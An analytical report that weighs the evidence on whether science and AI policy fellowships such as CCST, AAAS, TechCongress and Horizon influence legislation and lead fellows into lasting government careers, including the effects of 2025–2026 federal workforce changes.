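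"Changed course" could mean anything from correcting a claim in a memo or a speech to deciding whether an office supported a bill. The smaller changes were probably more common, since a fellow who had an effect every week would have had one more than 40 times in a year, and few of those can have decided an office's position on a bill. CCST's outside consultants wanted to know whether fellows' input affected the approval, improvement or rejection of legislation, but the two percentages don't separate these outcomes. Both percentages also rely on fellows' judgments of their own effect. The consultants interviewed legislative staff too, but Alberts and his co-authors give no comparable percentage for them.

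A former chair of the California Assembly's committee on toxic materials describes one change in *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, a set of responses to that article. Safety advocates had brought the committee a bill to ban certain chemicals from cosmetics. The committee's staff knew environmental law but were not scientists. Fellows found that the European Union already had standards that would satisfy the advocates, and that it had worked with manufacturers to make sure they complied. The bill's backers rewrote it to adopt the European standards, and American manufacturers later chose to follow them across the US market.

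This is a good example because we know what the bill looked like before and after the fellows' research. But someone else, such as a manufacturer already selling in Europe, might have mentioned the European rules. The chair was also a sympathetic witness who has a doctorate in astrophysics, had employed eight fellows, and takes credit for persuading the state to put $30 million into the programme.

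David Shorr, an outside evaluator of TechCongress, interviewed ten fellows from its first three classes and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them (*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, 2018). Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and five had taken part in meetings with visitors to the office. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Bills take longer than letters, and five of the ten fellows had been in Congress for only about three months when Shorr interviewed them.

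Fellows seemed especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, because they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had not updated its privacy protections as the law required. Another phoned other congressional offices to talk them out of technology proposals, and sometimes succeeded. Other aides might well have done neither.

The interviews can't show how often fellows have this kind of effect, and Shorr didn't set out to measure it. The project did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness", and Shorr put some suggested changes in a separate confidential report. Shorr still described the programme's success as "clearly evident", partly because fellows and hosts were so satisfied. By contrast, Benson Egglenton and Flinders (2025) looked for problems in a British programme. They interviewed 18 of its 25 fellows and ten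 people from host institutions, and identified nine main barriers.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) counted 174 American programmes that prepare researchers for policy work and found little data on their effects. It cites two early assessments as evidence that fellows contribute meaningfully to their offices, but Alberts was the lead author of one of them.

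### What the office would have done anyway

One reason to doubt these claims is that fellows are temporary and usually junior, and other people make the decisions. One former CCST fellow said, "At the end of the day, you're not the decisionmaker." Haselswerdt, Fine and Lynch, three political scientists who worked in Congress as fellows, warn against expecting to work on many bills that become law during such a short stay. They also think counting new laws is the wrong way to define legislative success.

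The office might also have acted without the fellow. In Shorr's sample, seven of the ten decisions to take a fellow stemmed from the member's committee assignments. An office whose member sits on a committee that oversees technology companies has to prepare for hearings about them with or without a fellow. The fellow's influence is the difference between the questions the member asked and those the member would have asked without the fellow, and nobody records that difference.

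Programmes' lists of achievements don't show how much the fellows added. TechCongress credits its fellows with "helping draft" a House subcommittee's report on technology monopolies and "driving enactment" of a law that bans imports from Xinjiang in China. To judge their contribution, we would need to know which findings or votes would have been different without them.

However, such lists probably miss some real influence. One fellow told Shorr that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", and fellows who do that well leave little record of their own influence.

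The best evidence on how fellows affect an office's decisions comes from comparing them with the staff who work beside them. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and a survey of 68 scientists and engineers who had finished a fellowship year in Congress. It distinguishes between "strategic" use of science, to support a position the office already holds, and "substantive" use, to help it reach one. Akerlof and colleagues expected fellows to make more substantive use of science, since fellows know the science and give the office more time to explore an issue.

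Fellows reported fewer difficulties in using science, but they used it for the same purposes as staff and in almost the same proportions. A later summary, *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024), attributes this to the structure and culture of Congress. Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, gives percentages in an account that a language model drafted and an editor checked. Staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively, to help form a new position, 19% of the time, compared with 68% and 18% for fellows. Each person described the five issues they worked on most, so the average fellow used science substantively on about one of them. Fifty-eight percent of fellows said that other considerations had outweighed the science.

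These results can fit with the California survey, because an office can correct a technical mistake without changing its position. A senator who opposes a pipeline may remove a wrong figure about leaks from a speech and still oppose it. The praise from TechCongress supervisors also suggests that fellows mostly helped offices do their existing work better. One said that a fellow "just made us so much faster", and another compared a fellow's contribution to switching from ordinary to high-definition television.

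Akerlof and her colleagues had no obvious reason to play down what fellows achieve, since one of them was AAAS's director of federal relations. But they studied subjects on which the parties are deeply divided, so many offices had probably taken a position before the fellow arrived. Fellows may have more influence on newer subjects, and most of the people Shorr interviewed in 2018 did not see technology policy as especially partisan. Akerlof and her colleagues also didn't compare offices with and without a fellow, so a fellow may have increased the total amount of scientific work an office did, even if the mix stayed the same.

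### Why CCST stopped choosing fellows for their publications

CCST's experience suggests that the most distinguished scientists are not necessarily the most useful fellows. Its early selectors judged applicants on how many papers they had published and where, and on how well they defended their research in interviews that Alberts and his co-authors compare to small oral exams. The programme got excellent scientists this way, but a few of them found it hard to settle into the legislature, where they had to work quickly with little information, cover subjects outside their field and listen respectfully to political opinions they didn't share.

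CCST therefore put leadership potential first among its criteria and scientific ability last. Applicants now explain their motives in a personal statement, where selectors look for humility, curiosity and self-awareness. Interviewers then ask how applicants have behaved, or would behave, in particular situations.

This lesson comes from a few difficult placements and the selectors' own judgement. CCST does not seem to have published a comparison of applicants' scores with their later performance. Everyone it considered also had a strong scientific background. Among such candidates, a longer list of publications may not make one scientist a better fellow than another, even if the legislature badly needs people with scientific training.

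Some of Shorr's interviews support CCST's conclusion. One of the TechCongress fellows with the most policy experience thought that being an activist had mattered more than being an engineer. One supervisor had the impression that AAAS fellows had trouble getting beyond their research specialty. If political skill matters most, an ordinary political aide might achieve much of what a fellow does. The former Assembly committee chair, however, valued fellows who could both analyse the chemicals in consumer products and negotiate the wording of bills with environmental groups and industry.

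### Careers that reached senior posts

Some former fellows have gained authority of their own. Jessica Tuchman Mathews, of the class of 1973, joined the National Security Council, and Ana Unruh Cohen became staff director of a House committee. Tara Schwetz, a fellow at the National Institutes of Health from 2012 to 2014, became one of its deputy directors, according to AAAS. In California, former CCST fellow Laura Shybut became chief consultant to the Assembly's utilities and energy committee and has hosted fellows in her office for five years.

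We can't work out from lists like this how likely a fellow is to reach a senior post. If AAAS named 20 former fellows in such posts, we would know only that at least 20 of its 4,645 alumni, or 0.4%, had reached one. The true share could be 1% or 30%. Looking only at a class with a famous member would overstate the rate. The class of 1973 had seven fellows, so Mathews alone makes its rate at least one in seven, but we can infer little about later classes from that.

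To calculate the share of fellows who reach senior posts, we would need a whole class, a definition of a senior post and a fixed period. Without a fixed period, older classes look better because their members have had longer to rise. The eight fellows who worked for the former Assembly chair are close to a complete group. The chair names employers for "many" of them, including the US Department of State and a New York energy agency, but doesn't give their job titles, so we can't tell how many of the eight hold senior posts.

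A researcher could use existing data to calculate how often fellows reach senior jobs in Congress. For *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2017), Montgomery and Nyhan licensed a database of everyone who had held a position in Congress since 1993, with their job titles. The researcher could look up every AAAS congressional fellow from 2000 to 2005 in a similar database and count how many became a chief of staff, legislative director or committee staff director within 15 years.

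The same researcher could look up the finalists, which would help to separate the fellowship's effect from the selectors' skill at choosing ambitious people.

### Whether expert staff change what a legislature does

When CCST first proposed the programme, some California legislators replied that they didn't need scientists telling them what to do. Between 2019 and 2023, the state allocated $31.5 million to it. Alberts and his co-authors think the new selection process was key to persuading legislators, but they acknowledge that the state had a budget surplus and needed to spend it on one-off items. Legislators evidently came to value the fellows, but that doesn't show that the fellows changed which laws were passed.

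In Washington, the first seven fellows may have noticeably increased the number of scientists on the congressional staff. Mathews told Pennisi that they more than doubled the number of PhDs working in Congress, which would mean there had been six or fewer. Scribner and Shoaf's higher estimate also included people with medical degrees. By either estimate, the fellows were a tiny part of the staff.

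Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, tested whether experienced aides help members of the House of Representatives pass legislation. They used a Legislative Effectiveness Score, which reflects how many bills a member sponsored, how far each bill got and how important it was. The average member scores 1 in each two-year Congress. For the years 1997 to 2013, the researchers added up how long each member's legislative aides had worked in Congress. In simplified form, their main model was:

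score = member's usual level + *b* × years of staff experience + other factors + error

The model includes each member's usual level, so it compares each member with themselves at times when their staff had more or less experience. This removes the effect of lasting differences between members, such as a lifelong interest in lawmaking. The other factors include seniority and whether the member chaired a committee. *b* is the change in score that goes with one more year of staff experience.

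For the average member, *b* was about 0.005 and not statistically significant. When the researchers used the experience of the longest-serving legislative aide instead of the staff's total experience, *b* rose to 0.0336. Five more years of experience for that aide were therefore associated with a score 0.168 points higher, or about 17% of the average score.

| Members | Experience measured | Change in score with five more years |
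|---|---|---|
| All | All legislative aides together | About 3%, not significant |
| Committee chairs | All legislative aides together | About 14% |
| First-term members | All legislative aides together | About 11% |
| All | Longest-serving aide | 17% (95% confidence interval 5–29%) |
| Committee chairs | Longest-serving aide | 36% |
| Members who were not chairs | Longest-serving aide | 14% (3–24%) |

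Crosson and colleagues found no gain from employing more legislative aides or spending more on them. This is discouraging for one-year fellowships, since a new fellow is an extra aide with no experience in Congress. A fellow who stays for ten years could become the kind of experienced aide who seems to matter most. In 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative aide in the average House office had seven years' experience.

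However, years in Congress are a poor measure of what a scientist brings to an office. A toxicologist may know little about procedure and still spot an error that experienced aides have missed. The score also covers only bills that the member sponsored. It leaves out bad proposals that an office helped to stop, as well as letters and hearings, which most of the TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed worked on.

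Cause and effect are also somewhat uncertain. Crosson and colleagues' method accounts for differences between members that last throughout their careers. They argue that it fully answers the objection that members who care about lawmaking keep better staff. But a member who becomes more serious about lawmaking may hire an experienced aide at the same time, and the estimated effect of the aide would then be too large. For first-term members, the researchers had to compare different people, because each member has only one first term.

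Montgomery and Nyhan approached the question through aides who moved between House offices from 1997 to 2010. If aides take useful knowledge with them, members who have employed the same person should become more alike. The model was roughly:

score = *ρ* × average score of linked members + other factors + error

For members linked by senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, *ρ* was 0.043, so we would expect a member's own score to be 0.043 points higher if the linked members' average score were one point higher. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true value under the model, ran from about 0.01 to 0.10. When Montgomery and Nyhan added policy aides, whose work is closer to a fellow's, *ρ* fell to 0.013 and they could no longer rule out zero.

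Montgomery and Nyhan did find a small but reliable similarity in voting records when they included policy aides (*ρ* = 0.028). Policy aides may therefore have some influence on how members vote, even if they don't help members pass more bills. But the similarity could also arise because similar offices tend to hire each other's staff. To check this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at the effectiveness of members who would share a senior aide only in the future. They found no reliable similarity, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

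*The Institution's Knowledge* (Ommundsen 2023) found that Senate committees with more experienced senior staff were more productive, while those with more experienced junior staff were less productive. Experience itself seems unlikely to make junior staff less useful, so perhaps committees where few people are promoted work less well for other reasons.

The House also provided a natural experiment in 1995, when its new Republican majority abolished legislative service organizations, groups of members that had their own shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* compares the leaders of these groups with similar members of the same party before and after the change. This difference-in-differences design is useful because the leaders had not chosen to lose their staff. The conclusion was that losing staff can make lawmakers less effective, but these were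 established staff, so the result may not apply to fellows who come for a year.

In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott (2023) describe a trial of whether contact with researchers changes legislation, in which they randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. Only one group received support from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a Pennsylvania State University programme that trains researchers and puts them in touch with legislators. According to Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, the supported offices used more research in their legislation and reported valuing research more. Because the offices were assigned at random, their earlier interest in research is unlikely to explain the difference.

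The researchers in this trial advised offices from outside, so it was not a test of fellowships. More research in a bill may also mean only that the office found better arguments for a decision it had already made. But a fellowship programme could use the same design when more offices want fellows than it can supply. It could assign fellows by lottery, then compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of offices that got one with those of offices that didn't. Most AAAS fellows work in executive agencies, where researchers would need a different measure, such as how often an agency revised a draft rule on technical grounds.

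## What AI policy fellowships have reported so far

AI policy fellowships are too new to have long career records. Most of the published results come from the Horizon Fellowship, which began in 2022. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, whereas about half of AAAS fellows go into policy work. Horizon's figure covers a few dozen people who finished recently, and Horizon chose them partly because they were willing to stay in policy.

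### Where Horizon's fellows work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions by January 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). It expected another 35, its largest class so far, to train and start work that year. Horizon also says the fellowship has helped "100+" experts into jobs, a total that presumably includes those 35.

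Horizon names many of the hosts, including the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment. However, neither the advertisement nor the call for 2027 fellows gives separate totals for agencies, Congress and think tanks. A count would need a rule for fellows who move between these categories. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was due to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch.

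The mix of hosts may also change under the 2027 rules, which let junior fellows go only to think tanks. Charlie Mlcek went from an economics degree to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow, and in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* describes being the first person to receive the congressional fellowship straight after an undergraduate degree. Under the 2027 rules, someone with so little work experience would normally be a junior fellow and so could not go to a congressional committee.

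Not all of Horizon's fellows work on AI. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 about fellows who were working on audits of AI tools and on biotech research in Russia. Another had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Horizon's retention rate covers fellows in all these subjects, so the rate for AI policy alone could be higher or lower.

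### What the 90% covers

The "over 90%" figure appears in the call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University reposted in July 2026. The previous year's call, reposted in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, makes almost the same claim about "our dozens of alumni". Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave a rate of 100% in an earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which made the case for funding Horizon. The assessment is undated but was probably published between November 2023 and January 2025, since it links to an article from November 2023 and refers to Antony Blinken as Secretary of State.

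| Date | Source | Size of the programme | Fellows who found a host | Alumni who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2023 to January 2025 | Founders Pledge | 50+ placed | 100% | 100% in policy and public service |
| 2025 | PCDN | "Dozens" of alumni | Not given here | More than 90% in policy and government |
| January 2026 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | 80+ placed, 35 more to come | 100% | "A large majority" in policy and public service |
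| July 2026 | Binghamton University | 100+ fellows and alumni | Nearly 100% | Over 90% in policy and government |

The fall from 100% to "over 90%" could be due to chance rather than weaker commitment among later fellows. Horizon advertises that its classes have more than doubled in size since the start. If the largest has 35 people, the first had at most 17. If those 17 were the only fellows who had finished when Founders Pledge made its assessment, and each had a 90% chance of staying, there was about a one in six chance that all of them would stay (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). A single departure would have reduced the rate to 94%.

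Horizon does not say how many alumni its current figure of "over 90%" covers. Fellows can serve for up to two years, so some of the 80 or more people placed by January 2026 were probably still fellows that July. Most of the 50 or more in the Founders Pledge assessment should have finished by then, so there were probably between 50 and 80 alumni. "Over 90%" would mean that at least 46 of 50, or 73 of 80, took a policy or government job. Horizon can probably keep track of nearly everyone in such a small group, so missing data are less of a problem than they are for AAAS.

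The definition of "policy and government" matters more, because it includes jobs at think tanks and presumably at advocacy groups and companies' policy departments. A fellow who spends a year at Carnegie and then takes a job there would count as a success without having worked in government. The figure is therefore comparable with CCST's 84% in policy-related careers or TechCongress's two-thirds, but not with the 53% of Presidential Innovation Fellows who continued in government. Horizon's examples of alumni jobs are all in public bodies, such as the State Department and the Department of War, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the share who work in government. A machine-written summary on an effective altruism website, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, makes this mistake, giving the share who move to "full-time government roles" as more than 90%.

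Horizon also doesn't say when it counted alumni's jobs. It writes that alumni "have transitioned" to these roles after the fellowship, which could refer to their first job or to any job since. On either reading, someone who joined an agency in 2024 and lost the job in the federal dismissals of early 2025 would still count. The first class had completed a year by late 2023, so even the earliest alumni had been out for less than three years in July 2026. Schacht's 17% refers to fellows' second job after the programme, which many Horizon alumni cannot have reached yet.

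Some of the full-time roles might be fellowships. Chris Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 former fellows from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that 72 (11%) went on to another fellowship (*Where do AI safety fellows go?*). Horizon is not one of the nine, most of which are research programmes, so its share may be quite different. But if Horizon counts a second fellowship as a policy role, some of its 90% could be people who have yet to find a lasting job.

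### Choosing people who mean to stay

AAAS treats a return to the laboratory as a success, but Horizon has a narrower aim. According to its advertisement, its core goal is to maximise the number of people who move into technology policy work. Zwetsloot said that Horizon therefore has to select people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. It also tries not to pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

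This is a sensible way to run the programme, but it means the retention rate partly reflects whom the programme selects. AAAS could probably raise its own rate by turning away applicants who planned to return to a university.

Horizon's pay has risen since Zwetsloot described this policy. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and the 2027 call offers $130,000, or at least $190,000 for the new senior fellows. A senior fellow could face a pay cut on taking a permanent federal job, since even the innovation fellows' GS-15 salary was about $164,000 in 2024. Inflation explains some of the rise, and Horizon may need to offer more to attract experienced people. But if pay helped to filter out people who wouldn't stay, it may now do so less effectively for senior fellows.

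Horizon's newest programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, has different aims. It sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible (Ogar, 2026). It pays from $170,000, or from $250,000 for senior fellows. Horizon encourages former government employees to apply and prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance. Many of these fellows could probably have found another government job, so even if most stayed in government, that would be weak evidence that the programme had started their careers. The programme might still be valuable if it got them into an understaffed office months earlier. Applications closed in July 2026, so it is too early to measure career outcomes.

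### How many careers the fellowship may have changed

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 90 of them work in policy a year later. If 30 of 100 similar finalists who were not selected also work in policy, the programme added about 60 people. If 60 of the finalists do, it added about 30, and if 80 do, it added only about 10. A programme with just 50 of its 100 fellows in policy work would have added more than that, about 40, if only 10 of its 100 finalists were in policy work without the fellowship.

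Small samples make the estimate less certain. The last column below shows the approximate 95% confidence interval for a comparison of 60 fellows with 60 finalists, which is about as many as Horizon could manage now.

| Fellows in policy work | Similar finalists in policy work | Estimated effect | Range with 60 people in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 60 points | 46 to 74 points |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 15 to 45 points |
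| 90% | 80% | 10 points | −3 to 23 points |

Horizon could therefore already detect an effect of 30 points, but probably could not distinguish an effect of 10 points from no effect.

There is some reason to expect that few finalists would enter policy work without the fellowship. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, and technical people without any can struggle to enter the field. Zwetsloot saw this while recruiting for a Georgetown think tank, where hiring AI specialists who had never worked in policy seemed risky. Founders Pledge adds that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government, but most of them presumably never tried, and fellowship finalists have shown much more interest in policy.

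A figure of 30% looks too low for Horizon's finalists, and 60% seems more plausible. Linos and colleagues found that 57% of the finalists for four other public service programmes worked in government at some point in the following years. The share would be lower in any single year, but higher if think tanks and other policy jobs counted. AI policy has also grown quickly, so a determined finalist now has more places to apply. The 60% figure is still a guess, because those four programmes recruit different people from Horizon.

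Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, and all of them felt that the fellowship had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Their accounts suggest that Horizon had some effect, but several interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and a fellow who credits Horizon might have found another route into public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

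### The missing comparison with finalists

Horizon does not appear to have published a comparison with its finalists. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes including Horizon, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Most of the programmes train researchers, so the gap is not limited to policy fellowships.

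Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff for admission. For example, a programme might score applicants out of 100 and admit everyone with 80 or more. Applicants with 81 are probably very similar to those with 79, although those with 95 may differ a lot from those with 50. If 90% of the people just above the cutoff are in policy work 18 months later, and 65% of those just below it are, the programme's effect on people near the cutoff is about 25 percentage points. The result may not apply to the strongest applicants, who are perhaps the most likely to find a policy job without help.

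According to Thomas-Walters, the programmes already have numerical scores, and public profiles would supply most of the outcomes. The main difficulty is that few applicants to any one programme score close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters suggests combining several programmes or, if that fails, comparing fellows with the applicants who came closest to being selected. Programmes would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for this use of their scores.

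Horizon's other services would further complicate a comparison of its fellows with unsuccessful finalists, because some of those finalists may have used them. Horizon also runs the Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people pursuing AI policy jobs, and it has helped more than 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting. If some finalists used these services, the gap between them and the fellows would show what the fellowship adds to Horizon's other help, and would understate Horizon's total effect.

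Even a good comparison would not show whether the fellow's employer gained anything. Thomas-Walters points out that a new job adds to a field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Horizon often meets the second condition easily during the fellowship, because it pays for somebody the office might not have been able to hire. The condition is harder to meet in the permanent job that follows. If a programme moved 30 extra people into policy work, but employers would have found equally good candidates for 20 of those posts, the field gained 10 people. Employers could report how strong their next choice was, but none of the audited programmes has published this information.

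Funders may have unpublished evidence. In a reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, said that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of MATS but not published them. Kidd expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was Horizon's first funder, so it may have studied Horizon too. But a funder's study could rely on the same alumni surveys, and outsiders can't check it.

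Kidd also objected to assigning places at random, because programmes might then train weaker people while AI is advancing fast. This is a reasonable worry about a trial, but it doesn't apply to looking up what past finalists did, because that wouldn't change anyone's chances of admission.

### AI work in the older congressional programme

Many TechCongress fellows now work on AI. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the assignments of its 15 fellows for 2026, and nine of the descriptions mention AI. Five of those nine fellows work for Democratic members or committee staffs and four for Republican ones, so both parties want fellows who work on AI.

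Few of the nine seem to work only on AI. Elizabeth Merrigan covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, along with online safety, privacy and the modernisation of the Senate. Jeremy Yu works for Representative Julie Fedorchak on AI and energy, including permits, transmission lines and data centres. Evan Straka, in Senator Mark Warner's office, deals with AI's effect on jobs and helps develop AI tools for the staff's research. The count leaves out Alexander Koch, who handles export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, even though those controls affect which countries can buy the chips that AI developers need.

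These assignments show what offices wanted help with, but not yet what the fellows achieved. TechCongress published the list as the placements began, so it includes no AI bills that the fellows drafted or changed. It is also too early to tell whether AI specialists are more likely to stay in Congress than TechCongress fellows overall, 27% of whom have joined congressional staffs. AI specialists may be in greater demand on Capitol Hill, but technology companies want them too and can usually pay more.

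## Which findings carry over to AI policy fellowships

Most of the fellows in these career studies finished before 2025, and few worked on AI. Two findings carry over to AI policy almost fully: many fellows leave when no job is waiting, and the evidence that fellows influence policy comes mainly from fellows and their hosts. The finding that fellowships raise later government employment carries over only in part, because federal hiring has changed a great deal since 2025. The finding that a good share of fellows return to their field probably doesn't carry over, because AI specialists face a different job market and Horizon selects people who mean to stay in policy. How much these findings matter depends on how soon governments make their most important decisions about AI.

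### Getting into government after 2025

Linos and colleagues' 30-point effect comes largely from the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which no longer exists. The programme let agencies convert fellows to permanent posts, and it probably supplied most of the people in their study. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that ending it would deprive government of highly skilled people, many with expertise in data science or cybersecurity. She also worried that ending it would discourage applicants for years by making government look like an unreliable employer. These are predictions, but they concern the kind of graduate an AI office would want to hire.

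The U.S. Digital Corps gives some reason for optimism that a fellowship can still lead technologists early in their careers straight to a government job. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reports that 71 fellows graduated in the summer of 2026 after serving at 21 agencies, and that 87% of them, or about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government jobs. If they served the usual two years, they joined in 2024 and kept their positions through the dismissals of 2025.

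However, the 87% excludes anyone who quit or lost their place before graduating. The Digital Corps is also much smaller than the programme that closed. If half of the 850 management finalists in 2023 became fellows, as in an average year, that class was about six times the size of this Digital Corps class.

The 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows of 2026 are another sign that the Trump administration wants technologists. According to GSA, their hosts include the Executive Office of the President and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards for AI. GSA's three examples of the fellows' work are AI tools that speed up infrastructure permits, the use of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a law on reporting cyberattacks. None concerns rules for AI companies. An AI specialist may therefore get a federal placement more easily than an ecologist,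 but placements that deal with regulating AI may be harder to get than others.

AAAS placements have suffered more. In early 2025 the programme's director, Rashada Alexander, told former fellows that changes in the federal government were affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni (AAAS 2025). USAID, formerly a large host, has since closed. Class size fell from 281 to 148, but the two totals may not be comparable, so the fall may exaggerate the damage. AAAS also warns that the size of a class changes in its first few months, partly because some fellows wait longer than others for security clearances.

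AAAS has responded in part by placing fellows outside the federal government. Six of the 148 fellows went to nonprofits, companies, think tanks and similar hosts through its new Pathways to Policy Fellowship. These placements probably have a weaker effect on government employment, because the fellows don't work beside the agency managers who might later hire them. At the National Cancer Institute, fellows' advantage in government employment came entirely from jobs at the group of institutes that had trained them.

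Six people are too few to change AAAS's overall results much, but AI fellowships rely more on outside hosts. From 2027, Horizon's junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces a group who will work on how government evaluates advanced AI models, protection against biological threats, and the AI safety workforce. These fellows may give agencies good advice, but the study by Linos and colleagues is a poor guide to how many of them will later work for an agency.

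There are also fewer government jobs to move into. Science agencies lost 94,999 employees, or 11.9% of their staff, between September 2024 and December 2025, according to *The Unraveling of Public Science*, a data collection from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation lost over 30% of its staff and NIST 15%, while the whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10%. NIST also more than doubled its spending commitments on research and development contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. One or two large contracts could explain the increase, but it may mean that more of the agency's technical work now goes to people outside government.

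When the government workforce shrinks, the effect of fellowships on who holds government jobs could shrink or grow. Suppose 60% of fellows and 30% of finalists would normally have government jobs, a gap of 30 points. If hiring halves for both groups, the gap falls to 15 points. But if agencies stop most ordinary hiring and still take people they have worked with, the shares might be 50% and 10%, a gap of 40 points. The Digital Corps figures are consistent with the second case, but we can't tell whether it applies without data on finalists for comparison.

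### Keeping a federal job

Linos and colleagues found that the gap lasted at least eight years, but that persistence is less likely to carry over to AI policy fellowships because the people in that study mostly worked under stronger job protections. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career jobs whose holders agencies can dismiss much more easily. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), the category will eventually cover about 50,000 people, all in "policy-influencing" positions.

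In June, President Trump made about 8,000 federal employees at-will under the new category, and agencies had one week to reclassify them (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The reclassified employees included epidemiologists and other scientists (Vergano 2026, *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*). By August, agencies were advertising vacancies that were already in the category or that they planned to move there, according to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Former AI policy fellows are probably more exposed to reclassification than most scientists, because advising on AI rules is plainly policy work and running experiments in a federal laboratory usually isn't.

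The rules on layoffs changed too, from 2 September 2026. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, explains that employees in an initial probationary or trial period no longer compete with colleagues to keep their jobs. An agency can lay them off without ranking them, or keep them and lay off someone more senior. In a layoff, a former fellow who has just joined an agency therefore depends heavily on its managers' judgment.

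After probation, the new layoff rules may help a successful newcomer. Agencies now rank staff by their three most recent performance ratings, with extra points for veterans, and use length of service only to break ties. The top rating earns 7 points and the second-highest earns 5. If an employee has only one rating, the agency multiplies its points by three. A former fellow with a single top rating would have 7 × 3 = 21 points, while a colleague with fifteen years' service and three second-highest ratings would have 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Veterans' preference could add at most 5 points, so the agency would lay off the colleague first if both held the same kind of post.

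Employees who think an agency broke the rules must now appeal to OPM instead of the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. They also can't challenge OPM's final decision in federal court, according to Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026). OPM director Scott Kupor argues that the board's backlog leaves people waiting months or years. Raymond Limon, a former board member, calls the new process "a paper exercise" because employees can't cross-examine witnesses before an independent judge.

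Science agencies have formally laid off 3,622 people so far, less than 4% of the decline in their workforce. The Partnership for Public Service also reports that 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. OPM classes most of these departures as voluntary, though the Partnership believes that many people left because they feared dismissal, disagreed with new policies or accepted a payment to go. Former fellows could leave for the same reasons even if the layoff rules favour them.

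None of this affects Congress directly, because members and committees can already dismiss their aides at will. The estimate from Linos and colleagues still gives some reason to think that AI fellowships inside government help people enter government, but it is much weaker evidence of how many will still work there eight years later.

### Leaving when no job is waiting

TechCongress, AAAS and Horizon fellows still have no conversion route, so they can stay in government only if an office has a vacancy and money for a salary. In the House, few such vacancies are for AI specialists. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire one for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and other members may follow. Even this post is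 a fellowship, although Moran is recruiting for it directly.

The lack of full-time AI posts makes demand look lower than it is. Moran told Irwin that every other office has somebody who deals with AI along with several other subjects. A former fellow could take one of those jobs, but would also have to cover the previous aide's other subjects, such as taxes or farming. Fellows who have learned to work on unfamiliar subjects should therefore find more openings than those who have worked only on AI. CCST had a similar experience in California, where some distinguished scientists struggled to move quickly outside their field.

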